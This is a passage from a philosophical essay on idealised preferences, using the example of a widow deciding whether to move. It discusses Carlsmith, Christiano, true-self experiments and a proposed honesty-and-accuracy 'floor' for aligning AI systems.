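One difficulty is that Ana may have conflicting attitudes about procedures. She trusts figures over her moods when she thinks about money, but when she thinks about people, she trusts what she felt at the funeral and suspects that figures make her cold. She can't resolve the conflict by using the procedure she favours, because she hasn't decided which one that is. A committee that can't agree on a voting rule has the same problem if it tries to settle the matter by a vote, because it would first need a rule for that vote.

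Carlsmith also asks why attitudes about procedures should outrank other attitudes. Suppose a man wants a colleague to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Most idealisations would remove the first desire and keep the second, as Lewis's account of valuing would. But the second doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about the first. We may favour it because we think cruelty is bad, which is a judgement about the content of the desires.

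A more serious problem is that if Ana's views about procedures set the standard for everything else she thinks, nothing can show that those views are mistaken. Yet people do criticise their own procedures when they see the results. Suppose Ana has always believed in making decisions by listing pros and cons, and her list favours abandoning a neighbour who depends on her. She might conclude that she should abandon her neighbour, or that lists are a bad way to decide what she owes people. To allow the second conclusion, we have to let her other values count against the procedure.

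Some people would also choose procedures that keep them ignorant. A man might want never to hear an argument against his religion, and might approve of any process of reflection that spared him one. If his present attitudes fix the conditions, those conditions need not include full information. If we insist that he would want the information if he thought about it properly, we are appealing to what he would want after an improvement he hasn't chosen.

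### Self-ratification and circularity

That appeal leads to Carlsmith's third possibility, using the procedure that the idealised person would choose. As it stands, this definition is circular, because we need to know how to idealise Ana before we can ask the idealised Ana which procedure to use.

We could instead look for a *self-ratifying procedure*, one that a person endorses after going through it. Let E(C) be the procedure that Ana would endorse after going through procedure C. C is then self-ratifying if

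E(C) = C.

This no longer requires us to know the right procedure in advance, but the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose Ana could spend her year of reflection in one of two ways. In the first, she stays at home, reads, walks and keeps a diary. She gets used to following her own thoughts and comes to value her independence above everything. She is glad she reflected alone, because other people's wishes would have kept her from noticing her own. In the second, she talks the question over every week with her family and neighbours. She comes to value closeness most, and she is glad she reflected in company, because on her own she would have forgotten how much of her life involves other people.

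| Ana after reflecting | What she values most | Does she endorse reflecting alone? | Does she endorse reflecting in company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Independence | Yes | No |
| In company | Closeness | No | Yes |

Both procedures are self-ratifying, and they give opposite answers about the house. Neither version of Ana has to be confused or misinformed. Each endorses the procedure that led to her values partly because she now has those values.

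It would be too strict to require that each procedure be approved by the Ana who has gone through the other, since neither procedure would pass. Asking Ana before she has reflected would mean relying again on her present attitudes. She might clearly prefer one procedure, but she would be choosing before she had learnt anything from either.

The test has some use. If a procedure left Ana feeling that her son had bullied her, she would reject it afterwards, which would be a reason to distrust the result. But a procedure can also pass the test for bad reasons. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

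We could add more checks, but each could be mistaken too. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He wonders why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers. People who only want better advice can stop when further checking isn't worth the effort. Stopping is harder to justify if the output of the process is supposed to define what is good, because a longer process might have given a different output.

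### Experiments on the true self

Someone who knows Ana well may say that only one of these women is really her. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied such judgements in experiments published in 2014. They described someone who had changed, or who felt torn, and asked observers how far the person's behaviour reflected their "true self", the person they were deep down. Observers tended to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good. When liberals and conservatives disagreed about what was good, they also tended to disagree about which behaviour reflected the true self.

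One study described a man in two versions. In the first, he believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. In the second, he believed that it was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Whether people favoured his feelings or his beliefs depended largely on whether they approved of what the feeling or belief led him towards. If they had simply thought that feelings were deeper than beliefs, or the other way round, they would have favoured the same one in both versions.

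These results are a problem for a questioner who hopes to avoid value judgements by asking which answer is authentic. A neighbour who values independence will probably think the real Ana is the one who wants to stay, while Ana's son may sincerely think the real Ana is the one who misses her grandchildren. Each may believe they are describing her when they are partly expressing their own values.

The experiments are compatible with people having true selves, and with observers sometimes being right about them. If people's deepest motives are good, an observer with sound values would often identify them correctly. Factual beliefs may also have influenced the answers alongside value judgements, since liberals and conservatives may disagree about, for instance, whether sexual orientation can change. And the participants were judging strangers from short descriptions. People who have known Ana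 for forty years have more evidence, though they probably also have stronger views about what she should do.

### Realism, convergence and partial agreement

A realist, who thinks some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, can accept Enoch's argument and take it as support for realism. If there is a truth about whether Ana owes it to her neighbour to stay, idealising has a purpose again. But the realist still has no independently known answers to test the conditions against.

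Carlsmith raises a further problem for realists who think that moral facts lie outside the natural world. If such facts have no effect on what people believe, any match between the facts and people's beliefs would be a remarkable coincidence. Realists can reply that mathematics presents a similar puzzle, or that people may not have found the answer yet. Neither reply helps a questioner decide whether to count the answer Ana gives when she is rested or the one she gives when she is grieving.

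Carlsmith once thought that idealising was a sensible policy whether or not realism was true. If reflection tracks an independent truth, people should reflect. If there is such a truth but reflection doesn't track it, they have no better method anyway. If reflection makes things valuable, it can't go wrong. He has become less confident in this argument because it assumes that "reflect" names a single procedure. Ana could reflect alone or in company and get opposite answers.

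The choice of procedure would make no difference if every procedure eventually led to the same views, but nobody knows whether they would. Some of the disagreement between Ana's states would certainly disappear as she learnt more about the stairs and the clinic, but the summers and winters show that sharing all the same experiences doesn't guarantee agreement. To test for convergence, we would also have to decide which procedures to compare. Brainwashing doesn't lead to the same views as careful thought, and everyone would exclude it. It is harder to decide whether to exclude the egoist novel and the preacher's sermons, and excluding them might be what produces the agreement. Carlsmith adds that convergence could even have a bad cause, if some idea were so infectious that it took over every version of a person who learnt enough to come across it.

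We can also accept that some questions have no definite answer. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but some people are clearly bald. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else. Whether Ana reflected alone or in company, she might reject the room in her son's house and refuse to sell to a buyer who was cheating her. Similarly, Bernheim and Rangel's ranking compares options only where a person's choices don't conflict.

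This seems the right response when people disagree only about details. It is less satisfying here, because the two women disagree about whether Ana should move, which is what she wanted to know. A vote between them would be tied, as it was with her two sets of tastes. If she included more idealised versions of herself, the result would depend on how many of them had reflected alone.

### Small steps and choosing for oneself

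Christiano replied to Carlsmith that asking what an idealised version of oneself would judge to be good is a useful rule of thumb but doesn't work as a definition. He suggested improving one's situation in small steps, endorsing each new step from the position reached by the last. Ana could begin by getting some sleep, asking her son to stop pressing her and checking the figures. Almost any version of Ana would approve of these steps, and after taking them she would be better placed to choose the next ones.

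The approach avoids an obvious weakness of self-ratification, because the person approves each step before taking it and not only afterwards. But the approach is harder to apply once Ana has dealt with the most obvious problems and must decide whether to spend the next month alone or with her family. Either choice could make the following one seem natural. She might approve every summer and every winter and still end up at 1/3 or 2/3 depending on where she started.

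Christiano accepts that even apparently simple steps involve value judgements, because people have conflicting desires and different ways of improving a person could balance those desires differently. He thinks this is easier to see in groups, where an early reform can change who has power over later ones. If Ana's family agreed to discuss the house every Sunday at her son's home, for example, her son would have more influence than her neighbour over each later discussion. Taking small steps is therefore good practical advice, but it doesn't give a definition of value that is free of value judgements.

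Carlsmith concludes that people have to make some of these choices themselves, without a hypothetical self who has already settled them. He still finds it helpful to imagine idealised versions of himself, including a ghost who can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives as vividly as his own. He would listen if the ghost told him not to do something, but he treats it as an adviser he can follow or ignore. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it.

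Carlsmith says that such a choice, though it may seem arbitrary, differs from picking one of two identical tins in a shop because the person choosing isn't indifferent between the options. He admits that he has no worked-out account of the difference. His view fits Ana's case quite well. After hearing from both of her possible selves, she has to stop asking at some point which of them is correct and decide which kind of life to live.

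The choice still takes place in some state of mind. Ana might commit herself to closeness on Tuesday, when she is lonely, and to independence on Thursday, after a quarrel with her son. If choosing is enough to settle the matter, it isn't clear why Thursday's choice should count for more or less than Tuesday's. Ana can accept this because she can change her mind and take responsibility for doing so. Carlsmith's view offers less to people who have to act on someone else's answer. A doctor treating Margo can't tell her to create herself by choosing, and if the doctor decides which of her wishes to follow, the doctor is making the choice for her.

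### Standards that don't depend on anyone's preferences

Another response is to rely less on respondents. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not align AI systems with aggregated human preferences, because people often prefer things that harm their societies or that they themselves would like to change. They propose a fixed minimum, which they call a floor. A system should aim to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would measure these qualities without asking what people like:

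| Part of the floor | What developers would check it against |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reality, for instance through the scores of a system's forecasts |
| Competence | Outcomes, such as whether a business plan produces a working business |
| Honesty | The probabilities that the system itself gives to what it says |
| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone |

Above the floor, systems could adapt to their users' values. An AI assistant that met these standards would not repeat the lie about Ana's stairs, even if her son asked it to and moving would be good for her. This would protect Ana whether she cares more about independence or closeness, and the assistant would have no view on which she should prefer. Kazeev and Phan want systems to adapt to people on questions like this, where no external benchmark shows which side is right.

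They consider the objection that the floor itself expresses the values of a particular culture, roughly those of the West since the Enlightenment. They concede that any defence they could give would belong to a tradition, as would the choice to rely on external benchmarks. But they think the parts of the floor differ in structure from, say, views about gender roles, since whether a forecast is accurate depends on what happens, not on what the population prefers.

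This is true, but it shows only that researchers can measure accuracy without consulting anyone's preferences. They could also measure how often children obey their parents, but that wouldn't make obedience part of the floor. To explain why accuracy belongs there and obedience doesn't, Kazeev and Phan need a judgement about what matters.

The floor also requires a value judgement. They acknowledge that someone has to choose which outcome competence refers to, since one could score advice about education by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They answer that the user's goal determines the outcome. But a user's goals can also vary with her state of mind. If Ana gives one goal when she is lonely and another after a quarrel, the developer still has to choose between them.

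The floor also seems insufficient for one of their own examples. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment, and they don't want AI systems to endorse the practice. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a ban on helping people break the law wouldn't exclude it there. Accuracy would require a system to tell parents about the harm that physical punishment does to children. But if a father accepts the evidence and still thinks obedience is worth the harm, he hasn't made a factual mistake. To reject his view, we have to judge that the child's welfare matters more than obedience.

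Kazeev and Phan's second defence is that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. They compare these to Rawls's "primary goods", such as rights and income, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. This is a good argument for much of the floor. Ana needs accurate figures whether she stays or goes, and both of her possible future selves would agree.

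The defence is less convincing for their strict rule about honesty. They say a system may not exaggerate how well a treatment works, even if doing so would help a patient keep taking it and an idealised humanity would approve. If honesty mattered only as a means to people's goals, a lie that served those goals better would be acceptable. They might defend the rule on practical grounds, since a system allowed to tell helpful lies would probably misjudge when a lie was helpful. Or they might say that patients are entitled to the truth, which would be a value judgement.

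Kazeev and Phan also describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind of AI they would want to deal with. On reflection, most people would probably choose accuracy over flattery. But the same people often reward flattery while using a system, and Kazeev and Phan prefer the answer people give when they reflect.
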